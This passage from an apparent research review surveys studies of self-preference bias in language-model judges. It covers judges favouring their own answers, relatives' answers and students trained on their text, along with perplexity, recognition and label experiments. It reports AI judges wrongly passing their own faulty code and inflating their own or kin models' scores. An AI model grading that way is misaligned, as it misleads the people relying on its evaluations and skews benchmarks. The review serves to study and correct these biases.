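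The text's predictability to the judge mattered much more. Judges assigned each word fragment in a relative's answer about twice the probability of one in an outsider's answer. Adding predictability to the regression cut the family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The researchers present this as an association, since some other trait might make text both easier to predict and more appealing to the judge.

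They also estimated that a panel with one judge related to a contestant reached a different outcome from a balanced panel, with one judge from each family, in 18.5% of comparisons. Not all of those changes come from favouritism. A panel made up only of Gemma disagreed with the balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons, largely because Gemma tended to choose the first answer.

The 6.7-point increase is also larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent entries in AlpacaEval's top ten as of May 2026, where the median gap was 1.09 points. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the two figures measure different things and AlpacaEval uses a different judge.

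The average lift depends somewhat on which judges are included. Removing Qwen's judge lowers it to 3.7 points, while removing any other single judge leaves it between 7.1 and 9.1. It stayed positive in all 72 variations of the analysis.

### Yes-or-no criteria

Many newer benchmarks have the judge decide whether an answer meets each of the specific criteria in a rubric, which leaves it less freedom than choosing an overall preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether rubrics remove favouritism, using twelve models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude families as both judges and contestants.

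Two of their benchmarks have a ground truth. IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and here each criterion was whether the code would pass a particular test. The researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly passed it. They then divided the judge's rate of wrongful passes for its own answers by its average rate for models outside its family:

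self-preference ratio = wrongful passes for itself ÷ wrongful passes for unrelated models

A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient toward both sets of answers. A family ratio is calculated the same way, but with answers from related models in place of the judge's own.

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had self-preference ratios above 1, but only two had ratios clearly above 1. On LiveCodeBench, eight did. The table shows the LiveCodeBench results for five of the judges.

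| Judge | Wrongful passes, own code | Wrongful passes, unrelated models' code | Self ratio | Family ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 11.91 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 8.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 1.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 1.18 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is high partly because GPT-5 hardly ever passes other models' faulty code. Llama 4 Maverick's extra leniency towards itself is 20 percentage points, more than GPT-oss-120B's 17, although its ratio is much lower. GPT-5 wrongly passed itself on 128 of 5,685 tests, which would add only about two points out of 100 to its benchmark score.

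Models that program well may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. GPT-oss-120B was more lenient towards GPT-5's failures than towards its own, which subtle bugs would explain but favouritism towards itself would not. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own code as the other model's, though each comparison rests on fewer than 250 tests. Either a preference for its own code or a mistake that GPT-5 repeats when judging could explain this result.

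The third benchmark, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and criteria that range from factual accuracy to tone. It has no answer key, so the researchers instead used the majority verdict of five judges, one from each family. GPT-5 was again lenient, with a self ratio of 1.54 and a family ratio of 1.37. After adjusting for how high each judge scored in general, GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B raised its own by 10.9.

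Several other judges were harsher on their own families. Llama 4 Maverick had a self ratio of 0.71 and a family ratio of 0.72, Llama 4 Scout had 0.80 and 0.78, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.90 and 0.91. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a family ratio of 0.89. Claude Haiku's apparent harshness depends on the comparison. When the researchers compared it only with contestants of similar quality, its self ratio rose to 1.13, while Maverick's stayed at 0.71.

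Maverick's own vote counts towards the majority verdict, which might have distorted its result, but removing the Llama family from the majority left its ratio almost unchanged at 0.70. The same change raised GPT-oss-120B's ratio from 1.00 to 1.26. A judge can therefore look impartial because its own vote is part of the majority, but this does not explain why Maverick grades its own answers so strictly.

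### Using human scores as the yardstick

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, found a similar mixture in older models. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, and three trained annotators scored each of the 5,364 answers on up to six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness to the source. The same nine models then scored the answers. The researchers fitted a regression in which a judge's score is the sum of several parts:

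judge's score = constant + judge's leniency + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if a relative wrote it) + adjustment for the quality being scored + error

Here β is how closely the judge's scores follow the human scores, γ is its self-preference and λ is its family preference. For example, if the other terms are zero, a judge with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25 gives an answer that people scored 0.5 a score of 0.4 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

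The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. The two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, especially on faithfulness. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, which is about the size of the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

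The human scores are also a weak point here. Agreement among the annotators averaged 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When human scores capture quality only roughly, the regression can attribute the quality they miss to γ, so a strong model looks biased towards itself and a weak one against itself. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B fit that pattern, but the self-preference of the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo does not. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from other language models, which makes annotator noise a less likely explanation.

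### Why the substitute test removed so much

These findings can be consistent with *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, even though replacing a judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average in that paper. That percentage is the share of the original measure that was error, and a large reduction can still leave an effect of ordinary size. On AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers 39.1% support. The substitute test reduced this by 83%, to an excess of 6.8 points, close to the average lift of 6.7 points in *Who Judges Matters*. That lift never included the votes that a poor judge gives to any wrong answer, so the same correction would reduce it much less.

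Excesses of similar size remained on two other open-ended tasks, ranging from 3.1 to 8.1 points on translation and from 9.1 to 12.3 on TruthfulQA. The reductions were steeper in maths, where many judges had no excess. None of the crossed experiments above included a maths benchmark.

The two methods also estimate different quantities. The substitute test changes the answer while keeping the same judge, and it covers only cases in which the judge's own answer was worse. A crossed design, in which different judges grade the same answers, usually covers wins and close calls too. A judge that decides every near-tie in its own favour would show a clear bias in a crossed design, but the substitute test would count those near-ties only when the outside verdict had gone against the judge.

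Each method makes up for a weakness in the other. The substitute test controls for poor judgment, which can make a weak model look more biased than it is in a ranking like Ansari's. The crossed design, unlike the substitute test, doesn't need a second answer of matching quality.

Newer models may also be more biased. The substitute test found larger excesses in the bigger Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaEval, and all its judges were older than those in the medical study. In that study, the more capable model had the higher rank bias in three of the four families, the exception being Google's. This is only suggestive, because the ceiling on Opus's score makes the comparison imprecise.

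### How much freedom the task allows

A judge's favouritism can vary greatly between tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which moved its own medical answers up by almost three places, showed hardly any favouritism on *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a set of human-written puzzles with community-verified answers. The accuracy that Sol credited to OpenAI's models differed by only 0.2 points from the accuracy that two Claude judges credited to them. Claude Opus 4.8 credited Anthropic's models with 0.3 points more than the other judges did. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which gave the judges only fragmentary reference answers, it credited them with 1.4 points more. The difference between the two versions is small, but it is consistent with judges favouring models from their own developer when the correct verdict is unclear.

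An average can hide favouritism on one criterion. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged how well five models, including itself, used software tools, and a program supplied the true scores. GPT-5.4 overrated itself by 1.2 points on average, which was well within the range of its errors for the other four models. But on sequence accuracy, one of the four measures, it overrated itself by 17.2 points and no other model by more than 0.8.

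*CAREBench* (2026) is a safety evaluation of how models handle risks to children, and its three judges are also contestants. The researchers found no strong tendency for judges to report fewer failures for models from their own families, and the comparison between models stayed much the same whichever judge they used.

*ProactBench* (2026) tests whether models offer useful help that users did not request. Changing the judge affected the winner's margin but not which model won. On one measure, GPT-5.5 led the runner-up by 25.5 points when GPT-5.4 was the judge, 8.2 points under Claude Opus 4.7, and 5.0 points under Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

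## Experiments on why judges favour their own kind of text

In a blind test the judge sees no names, so any favouritism must come from the text. Researchers have proposed three explanations. Under the recognition account, a judge recognises its own answer and scores it higher for that reason. Under the familiarity account, authorship is irrelevant, and the judge overrates any text it finds easy to predict, which includes most of its own. Under the attribution account, the judge gives higher scores to whatever a label or the conversation's layout presents as its own work, even when another model wrote it.

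These accounts make conflicting predictions. If an unrelated model's answer is as predictable to the judge as its own, the familiarity account predicts that the judge will treat both equally, but the recognition account does not. If a rival's answer is falsely labelled as the judge's own, the attribution account predicts a higher mark, while the familiarity account predicts no change. The familiarity account also predicts that the judge will favour answers from related models, even when it never mistakes them for its own.

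### Training models to recognise their own summaries

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models recognise and prefer their own summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 2,000 news articles from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, and had to identify either the one it wrote or the one it preferred. The score is the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of the two summaries, so 0.5 means no recognition or no preference.

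Without further training, GPT-4 scored 0.67 for self-recognition and 0.71 for self-preference on XSUM, and 0.75 and 0.91 on CNN. GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's scores were all between 0.43 and 0.58. This correlation is weak evidence that self-recognition causes self-preference, because GPT-4 was also the most capable of the three models, and people preferred its summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time.

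The researchers therefore directly changed how well the models recognised their own text. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (trained them further on a small set of examples) to pick out their own summaries of 500 articles. As controls, they trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary. The table gives some of the results for GPT-3.5.

| Extra training | Recognition, XSUM | Self-preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN | Self-preference, CNN |
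|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Pick its own summary (XSUM articles) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Pick its own summary (CNN articles) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Pick the longer summary (CNN articles) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Recognition training raised self-preference even though no training example asked which summary was better, and the effect carried over to the other collection. This is causal evidence that the training changed the preference, but weaker evidence that recognition was the reason. In the last row, training GPT-3.5 to pick the longer summary made it tend to identify the other summary as its own on CNN, and to prefer that summary to almost the same degree. Panickssery and colleagues treat the control runs as further points on the line relating recognition to preference. But the line would also appear if training taught the model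 a way of choosing between two summaries, which it then applied to any question in that format. The recognition and preference prompts are very similar, and the two scores nearly match in every trained row.

Some of the effect remains when the judge rates summaries one at a time instead of choosing between two, mostly in comparisons with human summaries. When GPT-3.5 rated single summaries from 1 to 5, recognition training on XSUM raised the share of the combined rating that it gave its own summaries from 0.53 to 0.75 against human summaries, but only from 0.50 to 0.53 against GPT-4's. Llama 2 responded less consistently. After XSUM training, both of its scores reached 0.79 on one collection and stayed slightly below 0.5 on the other.

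Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not prove their hypothesis. They also note that their experiments test whether models that recognise their own text well have stronger self-preference in general, and leave open whether a model prefers a particular summary because it recognised it as its own.

### Recognition may partly be a judgment of quality

The cause could also run the other way, if a model claims as its own whichever text it thinks is better. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) found strong signs of this in 21 models tested on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models recognised their own text almost perfectly when the alternative came from a much weaker model, and did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. In pairwise tests, models' recognition scores accounted for 61% to 89% of the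 variation in their self-preference scores, depending on the type of text.

Differences in quality don't fully explain how models recognise their own text. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how well each model would pick out its own text when the other text came from an equally strong model. In the main pairwise format, 21 of 23 model set-ups scored above chance. But recognition is much harder without a second text for comparison. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models had to name which of the ten had written a passage, and they did little better than guessing. Most of them also rarely said yes when asked whether a text was theirs.

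St. Amand and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning experiment with three newer models. Recognition training raised the models' preference for their own text by a median of 0.25 in pairwise tests and 0.07 when they judged one text at a time. It could also make a model rank its own answers higher when judging responses to AlpacaEval's instructions, a task unlike the training. The model had written those answers before the training, so they had not improved. Learning to recognise one's own text can therefore cause favouritism in a realistic evaluation, but this does not establish that favouritism in judges without such training comes from their weaker ability to recognise their own text.

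Pombal and colleagues asked nine ordinary open-weight judges whether they had written each answer, then recalculated the self-preference ratio, which compares how often a judge wrongly passes its own answers with how often it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. On the programming tests, the ratio was 1.88 for code the judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for code it did not. This fits well with the idea that recognition causes self-preference, but a judge that mistakes its faulty code for good code may also be more likely to claim it. On IFEval, where the criteria are simple instructions, the ratios were much closer, at 1.16 and 1.09.

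### Familiarity and perplexity

Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each one a probability based on what came before. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a judge gives the three tokens of a short answer the probabilities 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. Their product is 0.128, its cube root is about 0.5, and the perplexity, the reciprocal of that, is about 2. Another answer, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, has a perplexity of 5. The judge's uncertainty at each step was roughly that of a choice between two equally likely tokens in the first answer and five in the second. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it generated the text by choosing tokens to which it gave high probabilities.

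Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, each with two answers and a human vote, and first measured self-preference in eight judges. GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred its opponent's. Some of this gap may reflect the better quality of GPT-4's answers, since voters chose GPT-4 in 88% of the pairs that had a winner, and a few of its losses were probably matters of taste.

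To test whether familiarity explains the bias, the researchers grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often judges and people chose the first answer in each group. Four of the six judges they could test favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. The researchers then compared pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, those four judges treated their own answers much like any others, which would be expected if they favoured familiar text but not if they favoured answers they recognised as their own.

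The test could not include GPT-4, the most biased judge, or GPT-3.5, because OpenAI did not make their perplexities available. Of the six judges that remained, only Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b had shown much self-preference to explain. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also overrated predictable text, but the dataset contained none of their own answers.

Later results suggest familiarity is only part of the explanation. Pombal and colleagues found a self-preference ratio of 1.48 on the programming tests even among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, although the ratios for that quarter on HealthBench and IFEval were close to 1. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined judges choosing between answers in different languages. Answers with lower perplexity were more likely to win, but the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, and the bias towards English remained when the two answers were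 equally predictable.

All of this evidence is observational, because none of these experiments changed an answer's perplexity while keeping everything else about it the same. That would be difficult to do. Rewriting an answer to hide its author, for instance, makes it both less predictable and harder to recognise. Predictability may also be a proxy for taste. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, point out that a model may regard a certain style as good and write in it for that reason, as a person might imitate an admired author. Such a model would overrate its own text without recognising it as its own, and the text's low perplexity would be a side effect.

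### True and false labels

The effect of attribution is easier to test because a researcher can change an answer's label without changing the answer. Chae and colleagues did this with ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose 20 story elements from a shared list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles, and repeated the task 30 times. The models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities.

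For each judge, the researchers found 40 pairs of selections, one its own and one by another model, that it had rated almost equally without labels. They then showed the judge each selection twice more, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled as the work of "another language model", so half the labels were false, and averaged the ratings.

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
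|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label added 0.43 points, regardless of who had made the selection. The actual source made a difference of only 0.02 points, but the researchers had matched the pairs to have equal ratings. The second figure therefore confirms that the matching worked, and does not measure whether judges favour their own work when it is unlabelled.

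All ten judges rated selections higher when these were labelled as their own work than when they were labelled as another model's. Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label and lower ratings under the "other" label. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, added 0.30 points under the "own" label and took off 0.34 under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its ratings for "own", and GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings for "other".

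The effect was smaller and less uniform on research proposals. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, which a general tendency to favour one's own work would not explain.

Chae and colleagues also take their results as evidence against familiarity. Self-preference disappeared in their unlabelled test, even though a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. This argument is less secure because every selection used sentences from the same list. A judge may have found them about equally predictable whichever model chose them, and the researchers did not measure perplexity.

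Labels have not always had this effect. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on two summaries, GPT-4's score for its own summary fell from 0.73 to 0.32 on XSUM, but only from 0.94 to 0.89 on CNN. The XSUM summaries were single sentences, which may have left GPT-4 more dependent on the label. In the medical study, Ansari and colleagues found slightly less favouritism when the judges could see authors' names, whereas attribution would predict more.

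One possible reason is that a model may not know which name is its own. Lehr and colleagues had GPT-4o assign positive and negative words to "GPT" or "Claude". Through OpenAI's API, its assignments favoured GPT 51% of the time, which is essentially no preference. The figure rose to 91% when the researchers told the model that it was ChatGPT, and fell below 1% when they told it that it was Claude. The stated identity clearly caused the change, but sorting words is very different from grading answers. Ansari's judges were also newer and may have known their names.

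### The same action in the judge's own turn

A conversation can also imply authorship without stating it, because chat models receive conversations as alternating user and model turns. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate computer code and other actions for correctness or risk, and varied where the action appeared. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, the model either wrote and rated the action in one turn, or rated it after it had appeared in the model's previous turn.

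To test ratings of correctness, the researchers had the models write patches for real software problems and used the software's own tests to determine which patches worked. To measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones, they used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When GPT-5 rated its own patches presented in a user's message, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in GPT-5's previous turn and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated it in the same turn. The separation got worse because ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones.

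Placement alone did not cause the drop in AUROC, which was still 0.99 when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if they were its own earlier work. Across the coding tasks, ratings were inflated mostly when the model had written the code it was rating. The effect seems to need both the model's own text and a position that implies the model wrote it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible mechanism, in which a model checks its internal activity to see whether the text in its turn matches what it had intended to write. Another model's patch would presumably fail that check.

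Telling models who wrote the text had much less effect. Khullar and colleagues showed models identical insecure patches in a user's message and either told the model that it had written them, told it that another model had, or didn't name an author. Average risk ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale.

This result conflicts with the label study less than it seems to. Chae's 0.43 points are about 7% of the rating range, and half a point on Khullar's scale is about 5%. For the research proposals, the label effect was about 2%, which could easily go unnoticed within Khullar's half-point range. The insecure code may also have left less room for opinion than a list of story elements.

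### What this means for the judge's relatives

The experiments on labels and turns provide the cleanest causal evidence, because they change only the apparent author and keep the text the same. But a blind evaluation usually puts every answer in a user's message without a label, so attribution can affect the grades only if the judge recognises the author from the text.

Suppose a judge identifies its own text correctly 60% of the time and mistakes another model's text for its own 40% of the time. If inferred authorship affects ratings as much as Chae's label did, the resulting bias would be roughly (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.43, or about 0.09 points on the seven-point scale. Weak recognition would therefore produce only weak favouritism, unless judges respond more strongly to authorship they infer than to authorship stated in a label.

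If recognition is the cause, a judge should favour a relative's answer only when it mistakes that answer for its own. If attribution is the cause, the judge should not favour relatives in a blind test. It might do so if the organisers reveal the names, because Lehr and colleagues found that models also associated positive words with the companies that made them. If familiarity is the cause, relatives should benefit in proportion to how closely their writing resembles the judge's, and so should an unrelated model with a similar style. A shared taste acquired in training would have much the same result.

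Familiarity or shared taste is the explanation that best fits blind tests in which judges grade models related to them. The judges in *Who Judges Matters* favoured related models' answers that they had not written, and controlling for how predictable the answers were removed 61% of that effect. Li and colleagues found that judges favoured models trained on their text even though they could not recognise those models' answers. A judge's failure to recognise a contestant's answers is therefore poor evidence that it will grade them fairly.

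## When the judge wrote the contestant's training data

Developers often train a smaller model, called the student, to imitate the answers that a stronger model, called the teacher, gave to thousands of prompts. This costs far less than paying people to write the answers. Strong models are also popular judges, so a teacher may end up grading its own student. Li and colleagues presented the main study of this arrangement at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They point out that GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard (a set of 500 difficult questions), and that students of GPT models appear on all three.

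In their definition, preference leakage occurs when a judge related to the teacher gives the student a higher score than an equally capable, unrelated judge would. A judge is related if it is the teacher itself, belongs to the same model family, or is linked to the teacher by inheritance, meaning that one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on the other's text.

### Teachers grading their own students

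The main experiment used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as teachers. Each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. Li and colleagues then trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each teacher's answers, producing three students from each model. They started from the pre-trained versions, which can continue a text but have not learned to follow instructions, because the chat versions might already have learned from another model's answers. Students of different teachers then competed in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and all three teachers judged every pair.

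For two students A and B, the preference leakage score compares the verdicts of their two teachers:

score = ½ × [(own_A − avg_A) / avg_A + (own_B − avg_B) / avg_B]

Here own_A is the win rate that A's teacher gives A, and avg_A is the average of the two teachers' win rates for A. Suppose each teacher gives its own student 60% and the other teacher's student 40%. Each student's average is then 50%, so each half of the formula is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%, and the score is 20%. If the two teachers give each student the same win rate, the score is zero.

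In an even contest without ties, the score equals the gap in percentage points between the two teachers' verdicts. That gap includes both teachers' favouritism, so a score of 20% could mean 10 points from each teacher or 20 from one.

The table gives the scores averaged over both benchmarks, including additional tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
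|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Four of the six pairings show a clear effect, and the other two, which both include Llama, show almost none. The effect also appears in Chinese. With Qwen3-8B students trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 25.7% in English and 32.1% in Chinese.

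The scores behind these averages differ by benchmark. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 28.7% on Arena-Hard and 18.4% on AlpacaEval. Li and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's harder questions or its mix of topics may explain this, but the treatment of ties also matters. Judges can declare a tie on Arena-Hard, and the score counts only outright wins. This makes the averages in the formula smaller, so the same disagreement produces a higher percentage. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the 28.7% to 17.7%, about the same as on AlpacaEval. For the Qwen students of the same teachers, it lowers the Arena-Hard score from 37.1% to 25.6%, still above the 18.6% on AlpacaEval.

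### Which teacher is biased

The score compares two judges that each wrote training data for one of the contestants, so it cannot show which judge is wrong. Suppose one teacher gives higher grades to detailed answers, the other gives higher grades to short ones, and each student writes like its teacher. The score will be positive even if one teacher agrees perfectly with human readers.

A judge that generated neither model's training data provides a better comparison. On AlpacaEval, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's data was compared with one trained on Gemini's. Llama, which trained neither, gave GPT-4o's student a win rate of 49.5%, while GPT-4o gave it 55.1% and Gemini gave it 36.8%. Compared with Llama, GPT-4o therefore favoured its own student by 5.6 points and Gemini favoured its own by 12.7. With Qwen students, the differences were similar, at 5.4 and 13.1 points.

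Li and colleagues also had three people compare the Mistral students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions and took the majority verdict. The table shows how often each judge chose the student named first.

| Students compared | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's against Gemini's | 53.0% | 58.4% | 40.2% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o's against Llama's | 62.0% | 67.8% | 76.2% | 72.1% |
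| Llama's against Gemini's | 36.0% | 46.0% | 17.1% | 39.0% |

GPT-4o gave its own student five or six points more than people did in both of its matches. Gemini gave its student 12.8 points more than people did against GPT-4o's student and 18.9 points more against Llama's. With only 100 questions, a difference of ten points could be chance, so only Gemini's bias towards its own student stands out. Part of the 18.9 points may come from Gemini rating Llama's student lower than people did, whoever the opponent was. When Llama's student met GPT-4o's, Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 14.2 points more than people did, even though neither student was Gemini's.

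The same table suggests why GPT-4o and Llama had a combined score near zero. Against GPT-4o's student, Llama gave its own student 27.9%, about ten points less than people did. This offset GPT-4o's favouritism towards its own student.

In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues offered another explanation, that GPT-4o prefers Llama's writing and therefore favors Llama's students. They noted that GPT-4 preferred Llama 2's answers in 79.5% of a set of MT-Bench comparisons, while people did so in 73.6%. The results from the 100 questions give this explanation only mixed support. GPT-4o rated Llama's student ten points higher than people did when the opponent was Gemini's student, but almost six points lower when the opponent was GPT-4o's own student.

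GPT-4o and Llama may also just favor similar answers. If both overrate the same kind of answer, their ratings will agree and the score will be near zero, no matter how far those ratings are from human opinion.

### More distant relations

To save money, Li and colleagues ran most of their further tests only on the Mistral models trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini. They first varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

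| Relation between judge and teacher | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher learned from the judge's answers, then answered new prompts | 22.3% |
| Teacher learned from the judge's answers, then answered the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a Mistral student trained on the judge's answers wrote new answers, and a fresh Mistral was then trained on those. The second student was not trained on any text by the judge, but the score was almost as high as for a student trained directly on the judge's answers. This matters because a developer may know which model wrote its training data without knowing what that model was trained on.

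For the same-series test, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash remained the teachers, while GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as judges. For the different-series test, the judges were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The score in this second test was lower, at 2.8%, which may reflect the more distant relation between teacher and judge but could also reflect weaker judging. A judge that often picks at random gives each student about 50% of the wins, which hides any preference it has.

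Small differences between these scores mean little. When the researchers reworded the judges' instructions, the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini rose from 28.7% to 38.7%, while the AlpacaEval score fell from 18.4% to 16.5%. The gap between 22.3% and 19.3% may therefore not be real, though the one between 23.6% and 2.8% probably is.

*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) covers the reverse situation, in which the judge is trained on other models' text. It reports that two Llama judges initially preferred model-written summaries to human ones. Fine-tuning weakened this preference in every case, most of all when the training text was human-written. Training a judge on model-written text therefore does not necessarily strengthen its preference for such text, but this comparison does not show whether the judge comes to favour the particular model whose text it was trained on.

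### Training method, data share and student size

The 23.6% comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers. The score was 5.2% when the students learned from the teachers' choices between answers instead. Li and colleagues first trained these students on human-written answers. Each teacher then chose between two answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained the students on those choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. When the researchers skipped training and only put four of the teacher's answers in the prompt as examples, the score was −2.7%.

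Most developers do not train a model on a single teacher's text, so the researchers replaced part of the 30,000 answers with human-written text or answers from many other models, leaving the teacher's share at 10%, 30%, 50% or 70%. The score rose with the teacher's share, and they found no clear threshold below which the problem disappeared. A commercial model with a small share of one teacher's text in its training data should therefore show a weaker effect than the students in the main experiment.

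The first version of the paper concluded that larger students suffer more leakage because Qwen2.5-14B had higher scores than Mistral-7B, but those two models differ in much more than size. When Li and colleagues later tested 13 students from three series, larger students generally had lower scores. The score fell from 26.8% to 23.4% between the 1- and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 students, and from 31.8% to 25.6% between the smallest and largest Qwen3 students. In the Qwen2.5 series, the 3-billion-parameter model had the highest score, 35.4%. The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn surface features that recur in the teacher's answers, such as formatting, but they did not test this. Rewording the judges' instructions changed the average score for GPT-4o and Gemini by four points, which is similar to the drops of 3.4 and 6.2 points in the Llama 3 and Qwen3 series.

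### What the student inherits

The judges did not appear to recognize their students' answers. When asked whether a single answer was by their student, they were right 41% to 53% of the time, and when asked to pick their student's answer from two, 30% to 52%. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time in a balanced test. Yet BERT, a small and much older language model, learned to identify which of the three teachers had trained a student and was right 82.4% of the time, against 33% by chance. The students' text therefore clearly carries traces of the teacher. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites separate work by Wadhwa and colleagues that also found identifiable traces.

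Llama's 30% accuracy is odd because guessing between two answers would give about 50%. The model may have detected a difference between the answers but misinterpreted it. This would fit the familiarity account better than the recognition account.

Leakage depended on the type of question. Li and colleagues write in one place that subjective questions produce more of it, and in another that objective questions do, but their figures fit neither description well. The score was lowest for mathematics (7.7%), higher for writing (21.0%) and highest for programming (31.4%). Programming answers can be objectively right or wrong, but a judge that does not run the code must rely partly on how the code reads. A judge can check the final answer to a maths problem more easily.

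If the judge responds to style, changing the style might help. The researchers tried this and several other remedies on pairs of answers that people had already compared, with GPT-4 as the judge. They measured the result with a new quantity:

error bias = share of the opponent's rightful wins that the judge gives to the target − share of the target's rightful wins that the judge gives to the opponent

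The target is the answer that the judge is suspected of favouring, and a rightful win is one that people awarded. Suppose the target and its opponent each have 100 rightful wins. If the judge wrongly gives the target 30 of the opponent's wins and gives the opponent 12 of the target's, the error bias is 30 minus 12, or 18 points.

| Remedy | Error bias (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warn the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
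| Have the judge reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrase the text | 18.7 |
| Apply one general correction | 20.7 |
| Apply a correction estimated from similar comparisons | 7.3 |

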